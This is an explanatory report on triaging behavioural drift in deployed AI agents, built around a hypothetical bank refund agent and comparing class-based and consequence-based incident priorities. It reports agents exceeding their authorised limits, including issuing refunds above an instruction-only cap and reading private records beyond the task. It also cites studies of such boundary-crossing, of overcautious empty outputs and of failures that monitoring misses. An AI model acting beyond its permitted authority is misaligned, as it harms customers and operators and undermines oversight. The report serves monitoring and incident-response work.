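# Triage of behavioural drift in deployed AI agents: policy, capability and style changes and their incident priority

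## What behavioural drift is and what triage has to decide

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how a deployed AI agent behaves, measured against an approved baseline. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, together with the prompts, memory and software around it. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, file expenses and settle small claims. Agents are normally tested and approved before deployment. Afterwards, an agent may break rules it used to follow, do its task worse, or only sound different, sometimes when nobody at the company has changed anything. Drift can develop over months or overnight.

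Triage comes next: someone on duty has to work out what kind of change has occurred, how soon anyone must deal with it and whom to call. Practitioners have no agreed way of doing this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025. One participant found it "Unclear… what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

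### A bank's refund agent

An imaginary bank uses an agent to handle 10,000 fee disputes a day. In one, a customer writes that a €12 card fee was wrong. The agent looks up the account, checks the fee rules, and then refunds the money, refuses, or passes the case to a member of staff. Refunds above €100 need a person's approval. This limit is set only in the agent's instructions, and the payment tool doesn't enforce it, so the agent is able to breach it. Some weeks after approving the agent, staff compare it with the version they approved and find three changes.

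| | Approved version | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided refunds above €100 | none | 4 a day, over the limit by €30 on average |
| Disputes resolved correctly | 90% (9,000 a day) | 85% (8,500 a day) |
| Replies to customers | short, decision in the first line | longer, decision in the last line |

The excess refunds come to €120 a day. The fall in correct resolutions means 500 more wrong answers a day. Nobody has yet measured the effect of the longer replies, though every customer gets one. It is not obvious which change the bank should deal with first.

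It is also not obvious where to look, because an agent has several parts and any of them can change its behaviour. The model is the trained network, which most companies rent from a provider. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the operator (the company running the agent) gives the model in every conversation, including the €100 limit. Tools are the functions the agent can call, such as the account lookup and the payment. Memory is what the agent keeps between conversations. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes long-term memory as text that the system stores outside the model and returns to it when relevant. Retrieved data is what the agent fetches for the case at hand, such as the current fee schedule.

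Other sources divide the agent differently. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists only a generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists a model, a harness, tools and an environment, where the harness means the instructions and guardrails. Its example, an instruction to flag any expense over a hundred dollars, closely resembles the bank's rule. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for nearly everything between the model and the outside world. Anthropic and Hugging Face agree that the same model can behave very differently when something around it changes, and this matters more than where the boundaries are drawn.

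### A changed pattern, as opposed to a bad event

A baseline is the recorded behaviour of the approved version, including its normal variation between runs. The bank can record one by repeatedly running the agent on a fixed test set of disputes with known good outcomes. Where an answer has no single correct form, a model judge (a second language model) can score the agent's outputs instead of a human marker.

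The spread belongs in the baseline because even an unchanged agent shows ordinary variation between runs. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, gave two small models the same prompts twenty or thirty times each. With temperature, the setting that controls randomness in word choice, at zero, the number of distinct answers from gpt-4o-mini was still 24% of the number of runs, or about seven different texts in thirty attempts. For llama3.1-8b the figure was 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text. Her measure counts any rewording as a new answer, so the answers did not necessarily disagree in substance, but the results do show that one unfamiliar reply is not enough to establish that an agent has changed. Nicholson calls this spread "baseline behavioural drift", although the models themselves had not changed.

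So a single €130 refund is an incident, and may need action, but it is not drift until there is a pattern, such as four a day for weeks when the approved version made none.

Conversely, an agent can misbehave constantly without drifting. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting shortcut that the agent had no authority to take. They count "authorization drift" as soon as one action in one run crosses the boundary without an attacker's prompting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed it in 57% of runs, though they designed the tasks to tempt, so this does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. If an agent behaved this way on the day of its approval and still does today, it drifts badly by their definition, but its behaviour has not changed, and the fault lies with whoever approved it. Drift monitoring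 will not catch this case, because the baseline only records the behaviour the bank accepted.

A change is not automatically a fault, either. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, has a simple statistic for comparing two versions:

D = Pr[ g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x) ]

Here x is a request drawn from a test set, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions produce for it, such as answer, abstain or escalate. D is the share of requests whose outcome differs between the two versions. Some differences may be improvements, so a D above zero means only that there are cases to inspect.

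If the bank's possible outcomes are "refund", "refuse" and "pass to staff", a dispute that used to end in a €100 refund and now ends in a €130 refund adds nothing to D, and neither do the longer replies. D can also be much larger than the change in the success rate. The fall in the bank's success rate from 90% to 85% could mean that 5% of disputes went from right to wrong, or that 12% did while 7% went the other way. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites earlier findings in which a newer model did better on average but worse on particular items.

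### Changes the operator made and changes it did not

When the bank rewrites its system prompt, it expects the agent to behave differently, and it can test the new version, approve it and record a new baseline. Problematic drift is an unapproved departure from the baseline. Chishti and colleagues count only unintended changes as drift, and they worry most about a provider altering a hosted model without changing its name or address.

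They may have observed one such change. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They suspect an unannounced change by the provider. But they ran each prompt only three to five times and list normal randomness among the possible causes, so the case is suggestive at best.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes an older example. In March 2023, developers using GPT-4 noticed changes in its coding style and instruction-following without any announced update. The news spread through developer forums about a week after the change began, and no monitoring alert had fired. The paper also counts shifts in what users ask and the decline in quality as prompts grow very long as drift that the operator does not anticipate.

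The operator's changes cannot always be separated cleanly from everyone else's. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* gives the example of an engineer who switches off a safeguard during an emergency and forgets to switch it back on. Somebody at the company made that change, but nobody approved the behaviour that followed. Approved changes can also have side effects. If the bank shortens its prompt to save money and the agent starts to exceed the refund limit, the excess refunds are drift even though the edit was deliberate.

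A provider's new model can also make the old baseline useless. In that case, *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires the operator to suspend the agent at once and reinstate it only after recording a new baseline. This rule is expensive for a bank with 10,000 disputes a day.

### Policy, capability and style

Policy drift is a change in how often or how far the agent breaks the rules on what it may do, say or access. The test is whether it now breaks them more often, or to a greater degree, than the approved version did. The four excess refunds a day clearly qualify. "Policy" here refers only to these rules, but the word has a much wider sense in machine learning. Hugging Face defines a policy as the whole pattern of behaviour that an agent follows, which would make all behavioural drift policy drift.

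Policy drift is hardest to judge when the rule is unwritten. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The agent already has the contact record it needs, but it also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. They count this as a violation because their boundary includes implicit professional norms as well as explicit prohibitions. The bank's agent might likewise start reading a year of transactions to settle a €5 fee. If the rulebook doesn't cover this, the bank has to decide what it meant to forbid. It seems safer to call this policy drift until the owner of the rules says otherwise, because the agent could otherwise extend its reach wherever the rules have a gap.

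Capability drift is a change, usually a decline, in how well the agent does its core task. The bank's agent, for example, now gets the task right 85% of the time, down from 90%.

Capability drift can be hard to distinguish from added caution. Chishti and colleagues gave several Claude models a prompt with missing data and asked for JSON, a structured text format that other programs read. The older Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty because of security concerns. Whether the later models did the task worse depends on whether the operator wanted an answer from incomplete data. Similarly, if the bank's agent began to pass twice as many disputes to staff, it would break no rule, and every customer might still get the right answer. But the agent would resolve fewer disputes itself, which is capability drift unless the bank had asked for more caution.

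An agent can also break fewer rules simply because it does less. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick had the fewest violations, at about 3% of runs, but it completed only 27% of the tasks. A seemingly welcome fall in violations can therefore be the first sign that an agent has stopped doing its job.

Style drift is a change in tone, length, wording or format that leaves rule-keeping and task results as they were. Its test question therefore comes last. If the agent keeps its rules and does its task as before, do its outputs read or look different?

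Format changes are often mistaken for harmless style changes. In the same tests by Chishti and colleagues, Opus 4.5 wrapped its outputs in an extra layer of metadata. A person would read past that, but a program that expects the bare record may fail on it, and then the task has failed too. Changes in tone can mislead in a similar way. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, note that one model may be more agreeable than another and also less reliable under adversarial pressure. A refund agent that becomes warmer and starts to agree with customers who dispute correct fees has a capability problem as well as a change in tone. The bank's longer replies count as style drift as long as customers can still find the decision and no other software extracts it from the first line.

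### Other vocabularies

No published standard appears to divide drift into exactly these three classes of policy, capability and style. The closest match is a passing list in Chishti and colleagues, who write that silent updates can cause regressions in "functionality, formatting, safety constraints" and other application requirements. The three quoted items correspond to capability, style and policy, but Chishti and colleagues don't assign them incident priorities.

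Other sources use "drift" for different things. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) treats behavioural drift (new, unintended strategies) as one of three types, alongside semantic drift (away from the original intent) and coordination drift (between cooperating agents). AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* lists data, concept and performance drift. Only performance drift describes the agent's output. Data drift concerns the inputs and concept drift concerns the relation between inputs and outputs, so both are closer to causes.

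*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) sorts drift by where a rule was lost. In memory drift, for example, summarising turns an instruction not to delete files outside one folder into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) places the start of behavioural drift at the step where a single run leaves its task, temporarily or permanently, and does not compare behaviour over time.

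Rao and colleagues found that common terminology in the field is still "nascent", and their six categories of monitoring (functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts) do not match any of these schemes. Two teams may therefore both report "behavioural drift" when one has seen a single bad run and the other has seen problems over a month.

### Severity, priority and the escalation path

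Once the bank knows what has changed, it must judge the problem's severity and priority separately. Severity is how bad the effects are or could become, and it depends partly on the blast radius, meaning how many requests, users or organisations the problem reaches. Priority is how soon somebody must work on the problem, on a scale from P1 (at once) to P4 (in the next planned release).

Severity and urgency are different, though people often use the words interchangeably and severe problems are often urgent. Suppose the bank discovers that its agent will refund any amount to a customer who writes in Portuguese. If the engineer on duty removes the agent's access to the payment tool, the flaw is just as severe, but the repair can wait until morning. Removing access is containment, a step that limits harm before anyone knows the cause. A rollback, the return to an earlier version of the model,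 prompt, tool or code, may serve the same purpose. Conversely, a wrong closing time in the agent's replies is trivial on most days, but it needs attention within minutes if the branches close early this afternoon.

The escalation path sets the order in which people with more authority or other expertise are called in, and the deadlines for calling them. At the bank, it might run from the engineer on duty to the manager of the disputes service and then to the compliance department, with an hour allowed for the first step. The choice of path depends partly on the class of drift. An engineer can restore an old prompt but cannot say whether the bank must report the excess refunds to its regulator, and a compliance officer can do little about a fall in accuracy on card fees. People disagree about whether the class should also determine the priority. Some think priority should depend on the consequences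 of the drift, and others think it should depend on the cause.

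## Ranking drift by the kind of behaviour that changed

The simplest approach is to rank drift by class, with policy drift first, capability drift second and style drift last. The bank would then deal with its four excess refunds a day before the 500 extra wrong answers, and leave the longer replies until the end. This order can seem perverse, since the wrong answers may well cost the bank more than the refunds, and only the longer replies reach every customer.

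### Why a small breach might come first

One reason to rank drift this way is that a responder can usually classify a change before anyone knows what harm it has done. The engineer on duty can find the excess refunds in minutes by searching the payment log for refunds above €100 that no member of staff approved. Working out how much the wrong answers cost customers takes much longer, because someone has to reopen a sample of disputes and check which customers lost money. Meanwhile the agent keeps handling about seven disputes a minute. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, reasoned similarly about break-ins and viruses, and its *Federal Incident Reporting Guidelines* required agencies not to delay a report in order to learn more.

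A better argument is that when the agent pays €130, the bank learns that neither the written limit nor anything else restrains the agent. The average overrun so far, €30, doesn't reliably predict the next one. Losses from the fall in accuracy are more predictable, because tomorrow's wrong answers should cost about as much as today's unless accuracy gets worse.

A breach is also likely to recur. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a model that overstepped its authority on a task at least once did so in about 83–86% of its runs on that task. The argument applies only when the rule protects something important, and not every rule in a company's handbook does.

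Staff also tend to stop reading alerts when most are trivial, a problem known as alert fatigue. If the bank's monitoring raised one alert for every affected dispute, staff would get 10,000 alerts a day about longer replies, 500 about extra wrong answers and four about excess refunds. In a single queue, about one alert in 2,600 would concern a refund above the limit. A separate queue for refund alerts would let someone quickly read all four.

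Separate queues also let a team use broad detection rules for breaches and narrow ones for style. This eases a trade-off that SC Media describes in its guidance on agent incidents, where narrow rules miss new kinds of failure and broad ones overwhelm staff with legitimate edge cases. AWS says that treating every anomaly as equally urgent is a common mistake in monitoring agents and causes alert fatigue, but it gives no figures for how much separate queues help.

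### Asking the questions in order

To apply the rule, the responder works through three questions and stops at the first yes.

1. Does the agent break a rule more often, or by a wider margin, than the approved version did? If so, this is policy drift.
2. Does it get worse results on its task? If so, this is capability drift.
3. Do its outputs merely read or look different? If so, this is style drift.

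The logs can often show whether an agent broke a rule. SC Media suggests watching for calls to tools that the agent's task doesn't require, credentials that turn up in unexpected places, and output volumes more than three standard deviations above the historical average. A person should review these signals before anyone alerts the compliance department, because the bank's longer replies, for example, might trigger the volume check without any breach.

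All of these checks require a record of what each agent is allowed to do, and SC Media acknowledges that most organisations don't have one that is detailed enough. As a stopgap, it recommends a manual list of the agents that do high-consequence work, with their identities, permitted tools and owners.

Even with a list, the question about rules may be the hardest to monitor. Of the six monitoring categories that Rao and colleagues used, the closest to rule-keeping is compliance, which covers laws, standards and guidelines. It took up a relatively small share of the workshop comments and the literature they reviewed. The difficulties people raised were mostly about what to monitor for, and less about how. So many teams have yet to decide what to measure for the class of change that this view ranks first.

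To answer the question about results, the bank reruns its fixed test set. The D statistic from *RADE* can narrow down which disputes to inspect, and the framework pairs it with a separate correctness score.

A responder can reach the question about presentation only after answering no to the others, and "nobody has checked" does not count as a no. If the bank notices the longer replies but hasn't rerun its test set, the change belongs in the capability queue for now. The lowest class therefore takes the most work to establish, because somebody has to rule out the other two, while a single search of the payment log is enough to establish policy drift.

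A change that falls into several classes takes the priority of the highest one. If a shortened prompt has caused the excess refunds, the wrong answers and the longer replies, the bank has a P1 incident. But early on, the bank won't know whether the three changes share a cause, so it is probably safer to open three linked tickets, each with its own priority, than one. The bank may close a single P1 ticket when the excess refunds stop, leaving nobody working on the wrong answers.

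### From class to priority

The table below turns the classes into instructions for the bank's staff. It is an illustrative scheme and not a standard.

| | Policy drift | Capability drift | Style drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Logged actions that break a rule more often, or further, than in the baseline | Lower score on the fixed test set | New length, tone or layout, with rule-keeping and test scores unchanged |
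| Starting priority | P1 | P2 | P4 |
| Response time | 15 minutes | 4 hours | Next planned release |
| First responder | Engineer on duty | Engineer who knows the model and prompts | Owner of the customer replies |
| Containment step | Save the evidence, then remove or limit the permission | Return to the last good version, or send more disputes to staff | None |
| Next escalation | Disputes manager within 1 hour, then compliance | Disputes manager, if there is no diagnosis within a day | Capability queue, if customers or software miss the decision |
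| Closing test | No attempted breaches over a period long enough to reveal them | Test score back within the baseline's normal spread | Owner restores the old style or approves the new one |

P3 starts empty, which leaves room for a breach that the bank has contained or a style change that has begun to draw complaints.

The response times are judgement calls, and published advice varies. tianpan.co's *On-Call for AI Systems*, an engineering blog post, allows 15 minutes when an agent executes unapproved commands and four hours when a fall in quality affects less than a fifth of traffic. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* allows more time, with 15 minutes for triage, then up to four hours for a policy bypass and 24 hours for odd behaviour without confirmed harm.

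The first responders differ because the classes of drift call for different skills. A software engineer can trace an excess refund through the logs and confirm that the model is returning answers but, as the blog tianpan.co points out, often can't tell whether those answers are wrong. The blog recommends adding a machine-learning engineer to the rota to judge the answers, and a data engineer to check what the agent retrieves.

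Whoever responds also needs permission to act. Microsoft's *Establish incident response and post-mortem processes*, a training unit about an invented retailer, lets the first-line AI engineer roll back a prompt but leaves rolling back a production deployment to senior staff. In its sample postmortem, the incident lead wasn't sure who had the authority to roll back a model. The bank should decide before an incident whether the engineer on duty may switch off refunds overnight.

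The order of containment steps matters. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* has the team first take a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then revoke its credentials, and then warn the other systems that depend on it. A team that revokes the credentials first may lose the evidence. If the team only stops the program and leaves the credentials valid, someone may restart the agent with all its old permissions. AWS also calls for more than one person to authorise the agent's return to service.

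This full procedure would be excessive for the bank because removing the payment tool would halt every refund, including the thousands that are correct. Engineers can instead make the payment tool itself reject any refund above €100 that lacks a person's approval, a safeguard the bank should have had from the beginning. This blocks the four excess refunds without affecting the other 9,996 disputes.

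The closing test for policy drift has to allow for how rare the breaches are. In the training unit, Microsoft lets a team close an incident when service metrics have stayed at their baseline for at least 30 minutes (it also asks for a preliminary cause). That is reasonable for a failed checkout, but not for the bank. Suppose excess refunds arrive at random, at an average of four a day. If the fault is still there, the chance of seeing none in half an hour is

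e^(−4/48) ≈ 0.92

Half an hour without an over-limit refund is almost no evidence that the agent has stopped attempting them. A full day without one is much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is only e^(−4), or about 2%, if the agent is still attempting them at the same rate. Once the payment tool enforces the limit, the bank must count the refunds that the tool rejects, because completed refunds will then show only that the tool works.

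By this scheme the excess refunds start at P1, the fall from 90% to 85% at P2 and the longer replies at P4. The engineer on duty limits the payment tool and calls the disputes manager within the hour. A colleague who knows the prompts looks into the wrong answers the same day, and the longer replies don't require an overnight call.

### How published schemes would rank the same changes

The most similar published scheme is in the Agentic AI Lens, a collection of AWS guidance, which sorts anomalies into three queues. Performance anomalies trigger an automated investigation, behavioural anomalies go to a human reviewer, and security-relevant anomalies are escalated immediately. AWS warns that mixing them "can produce noise and under-response".

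These queues match the three classes of drift only loosely. AWS's performance metrics are latency (how long the agent takes to respond) and error rates. It treats the quality of the agent's output, its choice of tools and how often it passes cases to people as behavioural. The bank's fall in accuracy would therefore go to a human reviewer. AWS has no class for style, so the longer replies would presumably go to the same reviewer, if anyone monitored length.

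The excess refunds are harder to classify, because AWS does not define "security-relevant" and nobody has attacked the bank. Gartner analyst Craig Porter expects such cases to be the norm. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, he predicts that internal policy violations, not malicious attacks, will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. The article gives no basis for the figure, but if he is even roughly right, a security queue limited to attacks would miss most of the policy violations that the class-based view ranks first.

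AWS has a separate rule for unusual costs. *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* assigns those caused by the agent to its developers and those caused by the infrastructure to the operations team. The bank might first learn of its longer replies through a rise in costs, since model providers commonly charge by the amount of text.

Other schemes define some levels by the type of behaviour and others by the extent of the damage. In Microsoft's workflow, the top level, P0, is for agents that have caused harm, P1 is for policy bypasses, and P2 is for anomalies without confirmed harm. *AI Incident Response*, by Galileo, which sells monitoring software, puts unauthorised actions at P0, policy violations at P1 and "minor variations" in the ordinary backlog. The table applies each scheme as literally as possible to the bank's three changes.

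| Scheme | Excess refunds | Accuracy down from 90% to 85% | Longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative scheme above | P1, 15 minutes | P2, 4 hours | P4, next release |
| AWS | Immediate escalation, if security-relevant | Human review | Human review, if monitored |
| Microsoft workflow | P0, under 1 hour | P2, under 24 hours | P2 at most |
| tianpan.co | Top level, 15 minutes | Third level, 4 hours | Second level, 1 hour |
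| Galileo | P0 or P1, same day at the latest | P2, 72 hours | P3, backlog |

The excess refunds come first or joint first in every row. Microsoft's workflow rates them P0 regardless of size, because its examples of critical harm include unauthorised financial transactions. Microsoft classes an unauthorised action as a "capability breach" and reserves "policy bypass" for circumventing a rule that software enforces. The bank's limit was only an instruction, so what this report calls policy drift would be a capability breach in a Microsoft report.

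The schemes agree much less about the other two changes. The entry for tianpan.co follows from the post's own definitions, though it looks like a mistake. The post counts shifts in tone and failures to follow formatting instructions as falls in quality, which it ranks by the share of traffic affected. The longer replies affect all of the bank's traffic and the extra wrong answers only 5%, so the longer replies get one hour and the wrong answers get four. Few banks would want this result. A separate class for style prevents it, which is one reason to ask about results and presentation separately.

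Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI supports this ranking more loosely. IMDA, the government agency that produced it, recommends that organisations choose an intervention for each type of alert. Lower-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while higher-priority ones may require halting the agent until a person has looked. IMDA gives attempted unauthorised access as an example of a reason to stop the agent and call a supervisor. It also tells organisations to test task execution and policy compliance separately before deployment, so a company that does so will already have a baseline for each of the two higher classes.

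This agreement shows that many practitioners would rank unauthorised actions highest, but it isn't evidence that doing so reduces harm. The documents all give advice, and none compares teams that rank by type with teams that don't.

### Coarse labels and the second look

One objection is that the labels are too coarse. Refunds of €101 and €100,000 both count as policy drift, and a one-point fall in accuracy gets the same P2 as a forty-point fall. Galileo argues that context matters too, since a 10% drop in accuracy is an emergency in a medical diagnosis system but may be minor in a music recommendation system.

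The US government once set reporting deadlines by type of incident, but later dropped them. Under US-CERT's old categories, an agency had an hour to report unauthorised access, two hours for an ongoing attack that had disabled a service, a day for malicious software, a week for improper usage and a month for probing. Improper usage meant that a person had broken the rules on acceptable use of a computer. The bank agent's behaviour resembles improper usage more than a break-in, because the agent is allowed to use the payment tool but exceeds its limit. Whether a ranking by type puts broken rules first therefore depends on how its designers define the types.

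In *Federal Incident Reporting Requirements & Handling Guidelines* (2012), Millar told agencies that NIST had deleted the categories from its handbook and that incidents would now be ranked by impact and difficulty of recovery. US-CERT's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2015) set a single one-hour reporting deadline for every incident with a confirmed impact, and the 2023 version applies it to potential compromises as well. Agencies send their best estimate and correct it later, and the analysis of causes comes last.

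This history is evidence against using an incident's type to judge how much it matters. It is weaker evidence against using type to order the first hour's work, because the deadlines were for notifying someone. Unlike an agency sending notices, the bank's engineer cannot finish everything within an hour and has to choose what to repair first.

Defenders of the class-based view usually reply that the class gives only a starting priority, which someone should revise after a first look. The old federal categories partly worked this way. The deadline for malicious software shrank from a day to an hour if the infection was widespread, and the deadline for probing from a month to an hour if the system was classified. For the bank, a sensible rule would raise a problem by one level if it is spreading or if nobody can undo its effects. It would lower a problem by one or two levels once containment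 has held for a day, but only if the owner of the broken rule agrees, so that the decision isn't left to the on-call engineer.

When a responder can't tell which priority level applies, Microsoft's training unit recommends choosing the higher one, since it is safer to downgrade a P1 later than to treat one as a P3 and lose time. This is good advice for a single incident, but it can add to alert fatigue. If every doubtful case starts at P1 and nobody downgrades them promptly, they fill the P1 queue and staff learn to distrust it.

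A critic can fairly object that these adjustments partly rank drift by its consequences, since spread and reversibility are facts about harm. That leaves a more modest claim, that the class should decide the order of work until somebody knows enough to choose a better one. The class adds very little when a team can measure harm within five minutes, but it could decide the order of work for a whole week if an estimate takes that long, as it might for the bank's wrong answers.

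At the bank, the order changes within about a day. The payment tool now blocks unapproved refunds above €100, and the disputes manager agrees that the limit is working, so the breach drops from P1 to P3 while an engineer finds out why the agent stopped obeying its instructions. The fall in accuracy is still at P2, with 500 extra wrong answers a day, and is now the bank's most urgent problem.

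## Ranking drift by its consequences

By the end of its first day, the bank has ranked its problems by harm, which is where people who rank drift by its consequences would have started. They ask how much damage a change does, how many people it affects, whether it can be undone and how fast it grows. On this view, whether the drift is in policy, capability or style may help decide who fixes it, but doesn't affect how soon it should be fixed.

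The main argument for ranking drift by its consequences is that its class doesn't determine how much damage it does. *Evaluation Blindness* includes the case of Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system. From 1999 it produced accounting discrepancies, auditors accepted its output as correct, and prosecutors wrongly pursued more than 700 people who ran local branches. Horizon was ordinary software, but if an AI agent made the same mistakes, they would count as capability drift in the class-based table and start at P2, below a €30 overpayment.

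Two errors of the same class can also differ enormously in their consequences, even though each counts as one error in an accuracy score. *RADE* gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that one user asks to rewrite a meeting note and another asks to carry out an action on a customer's account. A mistake in the note means the user has to rewrite a sentence, whereas a mistake in the account action may mean the assistant has done something nobody authorised.

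To compare unlike failures, *RADE* multiplies the probability of a failure per request by the damage that one such failure does:

expected cost per request = p × L

For the bank's excess refunds, p is 4 in 10,000 and L is €30, which gives 1.2 cents per dispute. For the extra wrong answers, p is 500 in 10,000, but nobody knows L yet. The excess refunds cost €120 a day, so the wrong answers cost more if the average one does more than 24 cents of damage. If the average is €12, the size of the card fee in the first example, the wrong answers cost €6,000 a day, fifty times as much as the excess refunds.

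*RADE* treats severe clinical errors and the disclosure of sensitive personal data as harms that can't sensibly be priced. It sets a hard limit on how often each may happen, which no saving elsewhere can offset. It treats a refund issued in error as a harm the operator can price. Operators can also cap priced harms, and for high-volume support agents that take actions, *RADE* recommends very little tolerance for anything irreversible.

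### Impact and urgency

IT departments have long ranked incidents by consequence. The usual method comes from ITIL (2011), a set of best-practice publications on running IT services that the UK government then owned. Its glossary defines impact as a measure of an incident's effect on business processes, and urgency as a measure of how soon that effect will become significant. An incident can have high impact and low urgency if, for example, it won't affect the business until the end of the financial year. Impact and urgency together determine priority, which sets the deadline for action.

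ITIL's definition of an incident includes a reduction in service quality, so the bank's fall from 90% to 85% qualifies even though the agent broke no rule.

A working version is the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Enterprise Service Management Priority Matrix*. It has four levels of impact, based on factors such as the number of people affected, the money lost and the number of systems involved, and four levels of urgency, based on how long the organisation can wait. The grid below borrows the university's labels, but its cells are illustrative and use this report's P1 to P4.

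| Impact | Immediate urgency | High urgency | Medium urgency | Low urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | P1 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
| Major | P1 | P2 | P3 | P3 |
| Minor | P2 | P3 | P3 | P4 |
| Small | P3 | P3 | P4 | P4 |

The labels need written definitions, because people tend to overrate their own problems. The university gives the example of a "high priority" request for a new laser mouse when the old one works fine. It recommends a written policy with examples for each level, and training in how to apply them.

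A bank would also have to decide whose losses count. When its agent wrongly refuses a €12 refund, the customer loses €12 and the bank keeps it. If the bank counted only its own losses, some of the agent's wrong answers would look like savings, so the bank has to include customers' losses for the ranking to make sense.

### Severity scales for AI systems

Published severity scales for AI come mostly from security teams. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced one that ranks flaws by their consequences. In prompt injection, text from an untrusted source overrides the model's instructions. Microsoft rates this flaw Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user clicking on anything. If the user has to click, the rating falls to Important. If the attacker can only influence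 what the model writes, Microsoft assesses the flaw separately as a content issue. Poisoned training data falls from Critical to Low when the resulting model makes decisions that affect only the attacker.

The scale covers vulnerabilities, not drift. If the bank applied it to drift by analogy, the rating for an agent that ignores its refund limit would depend on what the payment tool then lets the agent do.

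OWASP, a software security organisation, wrote its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) for security staff who may know little about generative AI. The guide includes a severity matrix. Under the guide, responders calculate severity after declaring an incident and define the blast radius as part of the response plan. Declaring an incident may be the difficult step. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes OWASP's remark that there is no widely accepted definition of an AI incident. The firm's own examples include a model that drifts towards lower-quality output, but a security team with a narrower definition could decide that the bank's fall in accuracy isn't an incident, and then nobody would score its severity.

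How fast harm spreads depends partly on how much an agent does alone. Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) sorts AI systems by autonomy into those that act only under human direction, those that work independently but ask for approval of critical decisions, and those with no human supervision. The bank approved an agent of the second kind, but it now handles four refunds a day without asking, and no member of staff is in a position to slow it down.

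### Failures that nobody notices

A steady fault does harm every day until somebody stops it, so the total harm depends heavily on how long it goes unnoticed. Neither the ITIL definitions nor Microsoft's scale includes this. *Evaluation Blindness*, published in August 2026 by the independent researcher Priyanka Bajaj, rates each incident's detectability separately from its severity (low to critical) and its blast radius (six steps, from a single request to the general public). Detectability has three grades. An immediate failure sets off an alert within minutes, a delayed one comes to light within hours or days, and a silent one surfaces only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later.

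Bajaj also sorts failures into six classes by the part of the system that failed, such as the model, the servers or the monitoring. The class determines which team receives the problem.

Bajaj rated 50 incidents this way. The frequency figures exclude 14 of them, which are synthetic composites of anonymised company cases. The other 36 come from verifiable public sources, including court documents, regulatory filings and company postmortems, and 19 of these (53%) were silent. The median time to detection was 72 hours overall, but it ranged from two hours for infrastructure failures to 720 hours (30 days) for failures of the evaluation system itself. The bank's agent would give 1,500 extra wrong answers if the bank took 72 hours to notice the fall in accuracy, and 15,000 if it took 720 hours.

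The 53% figure needs care because cases that reach a court or a regulator are unusually serious, and 81% of the public ones are rated high or critical in severity. The overall median of three days also conflicts with the definition of "silent", since it would have to be longer if more than half of the failures took weeks to surface. Bajaj probably applied the label to any failure that no alert caught, however soon somebody found it.

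Bajaj also assigned all the labels alone. An engineer at Meta independently assigned failure classes to 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on every one, but the check didn't cover severity or detectability. Bajaj cites a paper by this engineer and discloses the link. The five evaluation failures are silent by definition, because in that class the broken part is the monitoring. Without them, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Alerts seem to miss a large share of the AI failures that become public, but the share for deployed agents in general could be quite different.

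### A failure budget for the bank

A failure budget is the number of failures an operator will tolerate over a period. It lets a team rank a slow decline by the date it becomes unacceptable.

Suppose the bank tolerates wrong resolutions in 12% of disputes. It handles 300,000 disputes in a thirty-day month, so its budget is

0.12 × 300,000 = 36,000 failures

The approved agent got 10% of disputes wrong, which comes to 30,000 a month and leaves 6,000 to spare. At 15% the agent makes 1,500 mistakes a day, and

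36,000 ÷ 1,500 = 24 days

If the decline began on the first of the month, the bank uses up its failure budget with six days left and ends the month 9,000 failures over. Someone should work on this soon, but it isn't urgent enough to wake anyone at night.

Cases with the same class label can also use up the budget at different rates. If accuracy fell by one point, the bank would have 33,000 failures in the month and stay within its budget. If it fell by forty points, the bank would have 5,000 failures a day and exhaust the budget in about a week.

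The ranking depends heavily on the tolerated failure rate, and the bank's is high. Bajaj proposes four budgets per 1,000 requests: 1 failure for critical decisions such as credit, 5 for customer-facing services, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. The bank's 12% is 120 per 1,000, which is looser than all four. However, Bajaj's budgets seem to count reported incidents rather than every wrong answer, since the worked example has only four failures in 600,000 requests across two services. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the bank was wrong to approve its agent. Bajaj says that the budgets fit banking and consumer rules but doesn't show how the numbers follow from those rules.

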